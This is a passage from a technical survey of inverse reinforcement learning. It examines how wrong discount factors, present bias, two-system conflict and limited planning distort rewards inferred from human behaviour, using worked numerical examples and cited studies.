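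Cao and colleagues' condition on the environment is hard to check in practice. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent condition that a computer can test. Let T_a be the table of probabilities with which action a leads from each state to each other state. If two experts act in the same environment with different discount factors, the analyst stacks the differences T_a − T_b into one matrix, where a is the first action and b is each of the others in turn. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank n − 1, where n is now the number of states. This rank means that if the states are scored so that all the actions available in a state lead to the same expected score, the scores must all be equal. The condition doesn't depend on the size of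 the gap between the two discount factors, although with limited data a small gap would make the estimates very imprecise.

Many realistic problems fail the test. Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of experts can identify the reward if the state includes a variable that evolves on its own, such as the weather or a stock market. People's choices can't show how much they like sunshine if those choices don't affect the weather. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features makes identification easier, and the two equations above work because the example has only two unknown rewards. Rolland and colleagues also warn that the rank is very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, which analysts usually have to estimate.

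All of this requires the right discount factors. If the analyst believes B's is 0.7, the same two equations give n = 1.55 and f = 3.64. If the analyst believes 0.9, they give n = 10.5 and f = 14.1. Both answers reproduce A's and B's choices perfectly.

### Experts with unknown discount factors

Yao and colleagues, whose experts share a reward function but differ in patience, worked out an exact test of whether one reward can explain them all under a given set of assumed discount factors. In their setting the reward depends only on the state that the expert reaches. For expert k, with an assumed discount factor γ_k, the softmax model requires

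σ log P_k(a | s) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) [r(s′) + γ_k v_k(s′)] − v_k(s)

for every state and action. The left-hand side comes from the observed behaviour. The unknowns on the right are the shared reward r and the expert's own value v_k for each state. Once the analyst has fixed the discount factors these equations are linear, so they fit the form Φx = b, where x lists the unknowns, b lists the left-hand sides and Φ contains the coefficients.

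The test for a shared reward compares two ranks. Write (Φ | b) for the matrix Φ with b attached as an extra column.

- If rank(Φ | b) > rank(Φ), the equations contradict one another and no shared reward fits.
- If both ranks equal (K + 1)n − 1, for K experts and n states, exactly one reward fits, up to a constant.

A unique fit may still be the wrong reward, as with the answers of 3.64 and 14.1 above. Each extra expert adds one equation for each state-action pair but only one unknown for each state, which makes a contradiction more likely.

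Their simplest environment has four states and a single decision. One action leads to a final reward of 10 with 95% probability. Another leads to an intermediate reward of 6 with 90% probability, and a third leads to an intermediate reward of 7 with 60% probability. After either intermediate reward, the expert then collects the 10. If the chosen action fails, the expert stays put. The direct route is best for discount factors below about 0.43, and the route through the reward of 7 is best above 0.88.

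For two experts in this environment, every pair of different discount factors, in steps of 0.01, was consistent with exactly one shared reward, up to a constant. Yao and colleagues tested each of these rewards on 100 random variants of the task. About 40% of the rewards did badly, losing on average more than half of the achievable value. A perfect fit to two experts is therefore weak evidence that the assumed discount factors are right.

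Pairs of equal discount factors never fitted two experts who behaved differently with a shared reward, because two softmax choosers with the same reward and the same discount factor behave identically. If two people behave differently, a clustering method that assumes one discount factor for everyone can therefore fit both exactly only by giving them separate reward types.

When experts always take the best option, the analyst can make different behaviours all count as optimal by choosing a reward that leaves the experts indifferent. Yao and colleagues found this when they extended an older method for such experts in the obvious way. The method assigned discount factors of 0, 1 and 1 to three experts who all behaved differently, which was possible because it gave no reward to either intermediate state. To prevent this, they had to require each expert's behaviour to be strictly better than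 the others' somewhere.

With three softmax experts, only the true discount factors passed the test. This is encouraging, but the result depends on the grid and on how much information the task provides. We can add a third person, C, to the two-goal example, with the same tastes and a discount factor of 0.8. The wrong rewards of 1.55 and 3.64, which fit A at 0.95 and B at 0.7, also fit C exactly at a discount factor near 0.828. A search in steps of 0.01 would miss that combination. Two of Yao and colleagues' environments involve many more decisions than this example and should be harder to fit by accident, but a grid search cannot rule out wrong answers between its points.

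Their practical algorithm is also less strict than the rank test. It matches the experts' average behaviour only to within a tolerance, which lets in more wrong answers. For softmax experts it produced these estimates in two of the environments:

| Environment | True discount factors | Learned discount factors |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision | 0.30, 0.50, 0.95 | 0.53, 0.82, 0.98 |
| Walk beside a cliff | 0, 0.20, 0.52 | 0, 0.31, 0.55 |

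The order is right in both cases, but most of the values are too high. This is probably because the algorithm looks for the most random behaviour consistent with the data and adds up the randomness over time, so a higher discount factor improves the score even when the behaviour stays the same. An analyst could use such estimates to rank people by impatience, but not to measure how impatient each person is, since the estimate was 0.82 for someone whose discount factor is 0.5.

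The learned rewards did better than the discount factors. Using these rewards on new tasks lost about 4% of the achievable value in the environment with a small and a large reward, and no measurable value in the cliff environment. The loss was 21% in the single-decision environment, where the algorithm got the reward of the starting state wrong.

### Small errors in the worst case

In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny error in the discount factor can produce a large error in the reward, so a value of 0.94 or 0.95 may not be close enough even when the true value is nearby. Their 2022 paper had left this open because it treated two reward functions as either equivalent or not, and so did not distinguish small errors from large ones.

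The proof measures how different two reward functions are after removing the differences that don't matter. Each reward function is replaced by the smallest of all the versions that differ from it only by potential shaping, or by shifting reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average, and this version is scaled to length one. The measure is half the distance between the two results, which is always between 0 and 1. At 0, the two rewards rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order, and at 1, in opposite orders. At 0.5 they are more or less unrelated, and almost all pairs of reward functions are about this far apart.

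Skalse and Abate proved that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong and actions have some influence on what happens next, no behavioural model that is unaffected by potential shaping can guarantee that the inferred reward is within any distance below 0.5 of the true reward.

Suppose a traveller with a discount factor of 0.9 can go to a destination directly or by way of a stopover. Arriving at the stopover brings an extra reward of 900, and leaving it one step later brings an extra penalty of 1,000. Together these are worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0 to the traveller, so they don't affect the choice of route. At a discount factor of 0.91 they are worth −10, which could easily outweigh everything else about the journey.

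Suppose two travellers both have a discount factor of 0.9 and differ only in their loans. One faces this loan, and the other faces its reverse, paying 900 on arrival and receiving 1,000 on departure. They behave identically, so an analyst who assumes 0.91 infers the same reward for both. But at 0.91, the first traveller's true reward makes the stopover worse by 10, and the second's makes it better by 10. If the loans are large enough, the two true rewards are almost opposites by this measure, so no single inferred reward can be close to both.

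The theorem also implies that any gap in patience, however small, can produce a spurious reward type. If two people have the same reward function, but one has the discount factor the analyst assumes and the other's differs from it by 0.01, the analyst will recover the first person's reward correctly. For some reward functions, though, the reward the analyst infers for the second person will be almost unrelated to the true one.

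The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often this happens. A single troublesome reward function is enough to rule out a guarantee. In the two-goal example, a person whose true discount factor is 0.94 would appear to value the far reward at 2.89 instead of 3, an error of 4%. The problem requires large positive and negative rewards at different times that nearly cancel for the person choosing. This may not be very unusual, since someone who is almost undecided about an expensive degree or a painful operation is weighing such rewards. Long delays also magnify small errors in the discount factor. Over 100 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 leaves a reward with 2.8 times as much weight as 0.98 does.

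Skalse and Abate suggest that an analyst may be able to escape the theorem by excluding such reward functions in advance, provided the true one isn't among them. They also proved that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee a good answer by their standard after an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour, even with the right discount factor. Since analysts always estimate behaviour from a limited sample, a method can fail this very demanding standard and still be useful.

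They proved a parallel theorem for the transition probabilities. If the demonstrator acts on one set of probabilities and the analyst assumes another, no distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards can be guaranteed, even if the two sets differ for only one action in one state. Their example is a grid on which the demonstrator's moves can slip, so a move to the right goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. If going straight right gives a reward of −1 and each diagonal gives 2, a move to the right gives 1 on average, the same as if every rightward step gave 1. An analyst who thinks that moves never slip cannot tell these two rewards apart from the behaviour, although the best directions under them are opposite when moves don't slip. A wrong noise level does no harm by this measure, because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward.

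### Small errors under stronger assumptions

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too found a bad worst case, since with continuous actions they could take any dataset and construct a demonstrator who differs only very slightly from the analyst's model but causes an enormous error in the inferred reward. But this demonstrator departs from the model at precisely the actions that appear in the data, and real people have no reason to deviate in that way.

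They then looked for conditions that exclude such cases. The reward has a known form with unknown parameters θ, and the data single out one best value. The main assumption is strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards at least as sharply as some constant c > 0. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. Under these conditions the expected squared error in the parameters is at most

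(2/c) × D

Here D is the average divergence, in nats, between the demonstrator's choice probabilities and the ones the analyst's model predicts from the true reward. If the model is wrong only about the discount factor, D is in turn at most

2 |A| R_max |γ̂ − γ| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. The reward error therefore has a ceiling that shrinks to zero as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, which is the kind of guarantee that Skalse and Abate showed to be impossible in general.

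The two-goal example shows how informative these limits are. Suppose a person's true discount factor is 0.94 and the far reward lies between 0 and 3. At the moment of choice D is 0.0009 nats, and the first inequality limits the error in the far reward to 0.12, close to the actual error of 0.11. For B, whose true discount factor is 0.6, the limit is 14, which is no help when the reward can't exceed 3. The second inequality is far too loose in both cases. It allows D to reach 80 nats for the person at 0.94 and 420 nats for B, whose actual D is 1.2. In this example, a small mismatch in behaviour does imply a small error in the reward, but knowing roughly how wrong the discount factor is doesn't give a usable limit.

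The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different problems. Skalse and Abate let the reward take any value on any move, which leaves room for the offsetting loans. Hong and colleagues fix the form of the reward beforehand, and in their experiments only one number is unknown. They measure error as the squared distance between parameters. Skalse and Abate object that two small rewards can be very close by that measure and still make opposite behaviour optimal. They also object that real data seldom identify a single reward, and that nobody has established how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

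Their test of impatience resembles the two-goal example. Simulated demonstrators move around a grid that contains lava, a waypoint worth 1 and a more distant goal worth an unknown amount above 1. 30% of moves go in an unintended direction. The analyst's model has the right discount factor for the task, while the demonstrators have lower ones, to varying degrees. More impatient demonstrators prefer the waypoint more strongly. On all three maps, the error in the goal's inferred value grew less than proportionally with the mismatch in behaviour, and small mismatches produced small errors. Each comparison involved one demonstrator on a fixed map, so the experiment could not show whether people at different distances from the goal would seem to want different things.

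Hong and colleagues also used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's position. They did not vary discounting in this game, but they collected play from ten people, who often crashed before moving far enough sideways because they misjudged gravity. They trained a program to imitate this play and treated the program as the true human. As they moved the analyst's model from near-perfect play towards the imitation, the error in the inferred position fell.

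This supports the idea that a better model of behaviour gives a better reward, with no sign of a sudden collapse. But the imitation pooled all ten players into one, which removed any differences between them before the inference began.

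## Present bias, naive and sophisticated

So far, impatient demonstrators have discounted exponentially, and the analyst has been wrong only about the size of the discount factor. Many people don't discount exponentially. They plan to start a diet on Monday, and on Monday they put it off for another week. Someone with a constant discount factor never drops a plan merely because the time to act has come. An analyst who assumes a constant factor must therefore attribute the dropped plan to noise or to something the person wants.

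### Why preferences reverse

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight

1/(1 + kt)

where a larger k means steeper discounting. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a person who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. With k = 1 and steps of one day, tomorrow's $110 is worth only 55 today, while the two distant payments are worth 3.44 and 3.23. When day 30 arrives, the person wants the $100 after all.

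The reversal happens because a day's delay matters less the further away it is. At k = 1, waiting from today until tomorrow halves a reward's value, but waiting from day 30 until day 31 reduces it by only 3%. Under exponential discounting, each day of delay reduces the value by the same percentage, so the ranking of two payments doesn't depend on when the person considers them. Skalse and Abate (2025) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that only exponential discounting has this property.

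Economists often use a simpler version, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, with the weights 1, βγ, βγ², βγ³ and so on. The present bias β, a number below 1, shrinks the value of every reward that is not immediate, and γ discounts each period of delay as usual. With β = 0.7 and γ = 0.99, tomorrow's $110 is worth about $76 today, so the person takes the immediate $100. When both payments are moved back a month, β shrinks them equally and the person waits the additional day for the extra $10.

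The hyperbolic pattern appears in many experiments, but it may not reflect a taste for immediate rewards. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, found almost the same pattern in tasks that need similar calculations but involve no delay. The pattern was also stronger in people who chose inconsistently or felt unsure of their answers, and it grew when the experimenters made the tasks more complex. Some apparent present bias may therefore come from difficulty working out what a delayed payment is worth. This difficulty would still affect how people plan rather than what they want, but the analyst would need a different model to correct for it.

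### One reward function, three gym-goers

Skalse and Abate illustrate the reversal with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits has a reward of 30. Going home instead of buying or exercising gives 0 and ends the episode. Discounting is hyperbolic with k = 1, so three successive rewards have weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the person owns the membership, exercising is immediate and worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

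The person's choice depends on how they handle this conflict. A resolute person keeps using the first day's weights, so they buy the membership and exercise. A naive person buys the membership expecting to exercise, but then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home and waste 1 on the membership, so they don't buy it.

An exponential discounter who always takes the best option buys a membership and exercises if the discount factor γ is above about 0.59, and otherwise does neither. No value of γ makes such a person buy a membership and then not exercise.

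A short calculation, which Skalse and Abate don't do, shows what an exponential model would infer from these people. Suppose they all choose by softmax with σ = 1, and the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.9. For simplicity, the people and the analyst all value each action as if later choices will be free of noise. The analyst fixes the reward for enjoying the benefits at 30 and for going home at 0, which removes all the freedom that potential shaping allows.

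As in the earlier examples, the inferred reward for an action is its value to the person minus 0.9 times the value of what follows. For the naive person, the inferred reward for exercising is −1 − 0.9 × 30 = −28. The inferred reward for buying is 1, because after becoming a member the naive person would rather go home, which is worth 0.

| | Value of buying | Value of exercising, once a member | Buys | Exercises, once a member | Inferred reward for buying | Inferred reward for exercising |
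|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 8.9 | 11 | over 99% | over 99% | −1 | −16 |
| Resolute | 1 | 2 | 73% | 88% | −0.8 | −25 |
| Naive | 1 | −1 | 73% | 27% | 1 | −28 |
| Sophisticated | −1 | −1 | 27% | 27% | −1 | −28 |

All four people have the same reward function. The analyst infers it correctly for the exponential discounter, but concludes that the other three strongly dislike exercise and that the naive one enjoys buying memberships. Neither shaping nor rescaling turns one row's inferred rewards into another's, so the three biased people can form three spurious types.

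A clustering method would need little data to find these groups. With ten people of each biased kind and a concentration parameter of 1, the hardest groups to separate are the naive and the sophisticated, who differ only in how often they buy. Separating them carries a prior penalty of 13.7 nats, plus a few more for the extra reward weights, and each extra episode per person adds about 2.2 nats of evidence for the split. About ten episodes per person, entered as one record, should be enough.

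Choosing a better discount factor doesn't solve the problem. The naive person's inferred reward for buying is 1 whatever factor the analyst assumes, because a membership that leads only to going home has no future value to discount. For the sophisticated person, an analyst who assumes a factor of 0.5 recovers the true rewards exactly but misses the present bias, because this person behaves just like an exponential discounter with γ = 0.5.

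Offering a contract that forces members to exercise would distinguish these two. The sophisticated person values the whole plan at 1 on the first day and would sign, while the exponential discounter values it at −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5 and would refuse. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that empirical researchers take demand for such commitment devices as evidence of sophisticated present bias.

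A single resolute person can be sorted into two types. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, a person chooses between an immediate reward of 2 and a reward of 3 one step later. If they start at this choice, they compare 2 with 3/2 and take the 2. If they start two steps earlier and keep to their original weights, they compare 2/3 with 3/4 and wait for the 3. The same person would therefore look greedy in records that begin at the choice and patient in records that begin earlier.

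A small simulation in Zatezalo's (2023) bachelor's thesis, *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior*, gives some support for these calculations. Zatezalo placed a small, a medium and a big reward on a 6 by 6 grid and ran maximum entropy IRL on agents that discounted differently. Although the true rewards were the same for every agent, the recovered rewards favoured the big reward for a nearly undiscounted agent, the medium one for an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9, and the small one for a naive hyperbolic agent. However, Zatezalo simplified naive and sophisticated planning in a way that may not reproduce either faithfully, and did not cluster the agents.

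### Inferring the bias along with the preference

Evans and colleagues tried to infer a person's bias and preferences together. Their example is set in a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar preferences, takes a longer route to the café to avoid the temptation.

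Alice's route makes no sense for a consistent planner. If she wanted a donut, the other branch was closer to where she started, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Beth's detour is also inefficient, but an analyst could mistake it for a love of walking. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* describes a similar grid in which the sophisticated agent's detour is both longer and more dangerous. An analyst who ignored the bias might conclude that the agent doesn't mind danger.

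To model both kinds of planner, Evans and colleagues give the value of an action a in state s a third ingredient, the delay d until the person would take it:

value(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + expected value(s′, a′, d + 1)

U is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the person expects to take there. A naive person predicts a′ using the delay d + 1, as if their future self will weigh rewards as their present self does. A sophisticated person predicts a′ using a delay of 0, since future rewards will be immediate when they arrive. Both choose their actions with d = 0, so only the sophisticated person predicts them correctly. Each restaurant has one reward on arrival and another a step later, which lets the model represent food that is tempting now and disappointing afterwards.

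The analyst starts with a uniform prior over the rewards, the strength of discounting, the noise level and the person's beliefs about which restaurants are open. Another variable records whether the person discounts at all and, if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each combination given the observed walk. From Alice's walk, the analyst infers that she is either naive or very erratic. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to the donut shop, because she set off for the café, but not strongly enough to resist the donuts.

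In another case, the same person goes out three times, choosing the donut shop twice and the café once, taking Beth's detour on the café trip. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, and the probability rises if the analyst's prior puts less weight on high noise. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the café trip as noise. A method that clusters trajectories under such a model could instead put the café trip in a separate reward type.

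The example shows that allowing for bias can reverse a conclusion, but the new conclusion is still uncertain, since a probability of 0.59 is not much better than a guess. Three short walks are consistent with several combinations of preference, bias and noise.

Evans and colleagues also compared the model with human judgement in three experiments:

- They showed 120 people Alice's or Beth's walk after two earlier walks that suggested a liking for the café. Participants rated four explanations from 1 to 3, and gave the highest ratings to yielding to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth.
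- Another 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without the earlier walks. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. For example, some suggested that Alice didn't know about the nearer donut shop. The model's three best explanations matched the participants' three most common ones.
- When 50 people saw the three trips, 54% judged that the person preferred the café.

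The last result is weak. Evans and colleagues report a 95% margin of 7 percentage points, which already includes an even split, and the usual margin for 50 yes-or-no answers is about 14 points. The characters are also fictional, so the experiments can show whether the model reasons as people do, but not whether either reaches the right answer. Still, the second experiment shows that people readily see temptation when they have evidence of a person's usual choices, but look for other explanations first when they don't.

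### Procrastination

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans simulated someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working gives a reward of −1. Finishing brings a later reward R, which falls slightly with each day of delay. The person waits until the last possible day to do the work.

A naive, present-biased person can do this while caring a good deal about the task. Take β = 0.5, γ = 1, a reward of 3 and a loss of 0.05 for each day of delay. On the first day, working now is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, while working tomorrow seems to be worth 0.5 × (−1 + 2.95) = 0.98. The person waits, and the same comparison favours waiting on each of the next seven days. The ninth day is the last chance to work, and working is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 0.3, so the person does it. A consistent planner with the same reward would have worked on the first day.

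Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to the nine days of choices. One assumed optimal planning with an unknown amount of softmax noise. The other also allowed hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength. After the person had waited six days, the first model assigned a very high probability to R being less than the cost of working, meaning that the person didn't care enough about the task to do it. The second model never assigned this a high probability.

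When the person finished the task on day nine, the first model's estimate of R jumped back to about its starting value. The model now treated the whole sequence as noise and so inferred almost nothing about what the person wanted. A clustering method that assumes consistent planning might therefore assign procrastinators whose records end on day six to a different type from those whose records run to the deadline.

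The second model's success depends on the work being equally burdensome every day. If the burden and benefits vary unpredictably, a patient person may also wait, hoping for an easier day. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) shows that an analyst can then infer β from the date people finish a task only by assuming a particular form for this variation. The paper finds no convincing economic reason for such an assumption in most settings.

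### Two systems with different rewards

Some psychologists attribute the same reversals to a conflict between two systems in one person, a fast, automatic system 1 and a slower, deliberate system 2. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) gives each system its own reward function and discount factor. For a person on a diet, a donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, and a kale smoothie is worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2.

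The person maximises system 2's reward minus a cost of self-control, which is ψ times whatever system 1 gives up. Kale today is worth 1 − ψ and a donut today is worth −1, so the person chooses kale if ψ is at most 2. If the snack is for tomorrow, system 1 discounts it more steeply than system 2 does, so the cost of self-control shrinks more than system 2's reward. With discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the person chooses kale for tomorrow if ψ is at most 3.3. Someone with ψ = 3 therefore eats a donut today and orders kale for tomorrow.

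Peysakhovich simulated such people, with ψ = 5, on a grid containing one donut and one kale smoothie, and gave each inference method 50 trajectories and the true discount factors. Ordinary IRL inferred that the demonstrators liked donuts, because those who started close to the donut ate it. An assistant that relied on this reward would offer a donut to someone whose deliberate preference was to eat nothing. IRL with the correct two-system model attributed the liking for donuts to system 1 alone. This result does not settle whether system 2's reward is the one that should count.

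In Peysakhovich's model, a naive system 1 doesn't anticipate that system 2 will restrain it later, while a sophisticated one does. Demonstrators with a naive system 1 kept well away from the donut, while those with a sophisticated one passed a step away from it. Fitting the naive model to the sophisticated demonstrators produced the same sort of error as ordinary IRL, which ignores the conflict between the two systems. The sophisticated model still ranked the foods correctly when fitted to the naive demonstrators.

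### When the analyst knows the bias

An analyst with the right planning model may still be unable to work out what would be best for a present-biased person. Skalse and Abate proved this for resolute, naive and sophisticated people who choose by softmax. They assume that the analyst has unlimited data and knows the person's discount weights, the noise level and how actions lead to outcomes. They also assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. Without this limit, a steady reward could have infinite value, because the hyperbolic weights 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity.

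The choices of naive and sophisticated people determine their reward function up to a form of potential shaping adapted to their discounting. Skalse and Abate also proved that every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in the biased person but has a different best policy under exponential discounting with factor γ. This holds in any environment where actions affect the chance of reaching at least one state before the end, unless the person's weight for a one-step delay equals γ.

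The gym example shows how this can happen. Suppose a second reward function gives 11 for buying a membership, −40 for exercising, −24 for going home after buying, and 30 for the benefits, as if the person enjoyed joining and then regretted it. A naive person with k = 1 values buying at 11 − 40/2 + 30/3 = 1, as before. Once a member, this person values exercising at −40 + 30/2 = −25 and going home at −24, so exercising is still worse by 1. A sophisticated person's choices don't change either.

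For a patient planner with γ = 0.9, however, the two reward functions lead to different choices. Under the original, joining and exercising is worth 8.9, so the person should join. Under the second, it is worth 11 − 36 + 24.3 = −0.7, so the person should stay at home. An assistant could not determine which advice to give from any amount of data on naive or sophisticated gym-goers with k = 1.

This is the same problem as the traveller's offsetting loans, except that there the analyst could avoid it by planning with the traveller's own discount factor. Planning with a hyperbolic demonstrator's own weights would reproduce the reversals that the assistant is supposed to help with. Choosing γ = 0.5 to match the one-step weight would avoid the problem in some environments, but Skalse and Abate proved that it still occurs in others, because the weights differ at longer delays.

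A clustering method with a perfect model of present bias could therefore avoid the spurious types in the gym example and still produce a type that is hard to interpret. If half the naive gym-goers had the original reward function and half had the thrill-and-regret one, they would behave identically and the method would group them together. Adding sophisticated people with the same k would not help tell the two reward functions apart, since both fit their behavior too. Adding an exponential discounter known to share the group's wants would help, because with γ = 0.9 this person would almost always join under the original rewards but only about a third of the time under the thrill-and-regret ones.

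Stronger assumptions about the reward can also remove the ambiguity. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, proved that when a problem has a fixed end date, changes in a sophisticated person's choices over time can reveal their discount factor, present bias and utility function. In Skalse and Abate's setting, no state can occur twice in an episode, so every state can have its own unrelated reward, and a change in behaviour as the end approaches could reflect a change in rewards. That change in behaviour is evidence about discounting only if the analyst can assume that the person's preferences stay the same throughout the episode.

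## Short-sighted and limited planning

Everyone in the examples so far gave distant rewards some weight. Many people give them none because they never think that far ahead. A chess player who reads four moves ahead hasn't considered the fifth, which is different from discounting it.

### A hard limit on foresight

Under bounded planning, as Skalse and Abate define it, every reward up to n steps away has a weight of 1 and every later reward has a weight of 0. In the two-goal example, a new person, D, has the same tastes and noise level as A and B but looks only three steps ahead. D gives full weight to the near reward and none to the far reward, which is four steps away, so D takes the far reward only 12% of the time, because of noise.

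Raising the far reward from 3 to 300 makes no difference to D. But B, whose discount factor is 0.6, prefers the far reward once it exceeds about 4.6, and would take a reward of 300 almost every time.

An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 and fixes the near reward at 1 infers a far reward of −0.06 for D, whether the true value is 3 or 300. Changing the discount factor doesn't help, because at this noise level an exponential discounter who values the two rewards at 1 and 3 takes the far one at least 34% of the time, however impatient they are. More generally, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that no discount factor can reproduce a cut-off, even after rescaling, because exponential weights never reach zero.

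Knowing D's horizon doesn't reveal the value of the far reward either, because D makes the same choices whether it is 3 or 300. Skalse and Abate prove that present-biased people's choices may not determine what would be best for them, and their theorem also covers bounded planners. To find out how much D values the far reward, the analyst has to watch D choose when that reward is closer.

People differ in how far ahead they look. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) cites an estimate that human players of one board game search 4 to 6 plies (single moves by one player) ahead, and that experts search deeper. Language models playing the same game searched less deeply than people.

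### When the reward comes into view

Suppose the near reward is two steps away and the far one is four, and that D unexpectedly gets to choose again after one step. D takes the far reward 12% of the time at the first choice and 98% of the time at the second, when that reward is three steps away. B, who discounts exponentially, takes the far reward 51% of the time at the first choice and 52% at the second.

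An analyst who assumes 0.95 infers a far reward of −0.12 from D's first choices and 3.44 from the second. A method that divides each record into segments could report a change of goal, while Choi and Kim's method, which uses one reward function per trajectory, would have to fit both sets of choices with a single value. If the record contains equal numbers of first and second choices, the best such value is about 1.26, which predicts that D takes the far reward 56% of the time at both points. This prediction is badly wrong at both, and adding more types of the same kind would not fix it.

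### Plans the person never considers

Someone can look far enough ahead and still miss a good option because they examine only some of the possible plans. Suppose a person has A's tastes and patience but overlooks the far reward on 60% of occasions. They take it 38% of the time, so they look very much like B to the analyst.

| | Takes a far reward of 3 | Far reward inferred at γ̂ = 0.95 | Takes a far reward of 300 |
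|---|---|---|---|
| B, discount factor 0.6 | 40% | 0.91 | almost 100% |
| D, looks three steps ahead | 12% | −0.06 | 12% |
| Overlooks the far reward 60% of the time | 38% | 0.87 | 40% |

A clustering method would probably put B and the person who overlooks the far reward in one type and D in another, although all three want the same things. The first two differ only in the last column, and an analyst who never varies the size of the reward won't see that difference.

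People's oversights in planning are often systematic. Kim, Jeong and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large loss could make people stop exploring a line of play. An analyst who assumed that these people had searched every line might overestimate how much they dislike losses.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who plan around only some of the objects on the road. In their example, the reward is 100 for reaching the goal and −100 for hitting a parked car, and a car on ice slips sideways with probability 0.4. A driver who attends to the ice avoids both icy patches. A driver with a strong tendency to ignore ice drives over both and risks hitting the parked cars, so an observer could easily conclude that this driver doesn't mind crashing.

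They simulated 1,000 drivers with the same rewards but different attention biases, and estimated the biases from 125 trajectories per driver. The estimates were better for biases with minor consequences, such as ignoring traffic cones, than for ignoring parked cars. The estimation procedure was given the rewards, so it could not split the drivers into spurious reward types.

### Planners who stop early

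*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) models people who plan a little, act, and then plan again. The planner draws a random search budget, the number of situations to explore before stopping. They mostly explore situations on routes that seem short, judging by the distance covered so far plus a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal. When the budget runs out, they follow the best partial plan found so far, then search again. Unlike D, such a planner still moves towards a goal beyond the searched area, because they favour situations that they estimate are closer to it.

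In one maze, a player who wants a blue gem uses a key to open a door and get closer to it, without realising that the route needs two more keys. The player can no longer reach the gem. The analyst's program keeps many guesses about the player's goal and current plan, extends each guess as new moves arrive, and gives more weight to those that predicted the moves. It correctly identifies the blue gem as the goal, even though the player never gets it.

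Three-quarters of the way through each path, the program's top guess was right 74% of the time in the gem mazes, which have three possible goals, and 87% of the time in a computer-intrusion task with 20. Bayesian IRL with softmax choice did no better than chance in either, mostly because its calculations did not finish in such large environments. A version that knew in advance which situations the paths would visit scored 80% and 100%. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how much computation the methods need than about the harm done by ignoring limited planning.

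Agreement with human judgement is better evidence for the planning model. Eight people guessed the goals behind ten paths, six of which involved detours or failures. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the program's and only 0.51 with those of the better-informed IRL version. These correlations measure how closely the guesses match human judgement, which is not quite the same as measuring whether they are correct.

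Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the program on planners that differed from its assumptions. In a block-spelling task, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the planners used a cruder distance estimate than the program assumed. In the gem mazes, it rose from 73% to 90% when they used a better one. The program also inferred the goals of five human players, with 79% accuracy in the gem mazes. With only three gems, some players must have shared a goal, but the published accuracy pools all five. The program chooses from a fixed list of goals for each path and does not group the players.

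### Careful and careless choosers

Noise creates the ambiguity of scale mentioned earlier: doubling σ has the same effect on choices as halving every reward. Dividing the softmax equations by σ shows why:

Q(s, a)/σ = r(s, a)/σ + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)/σ

V(s)/σ = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

The choice probabilities depend only on Q/σ, which depends on the rewards and the noise level only through r/σ. The data therefore determine r/σ, but not r and σ separately.

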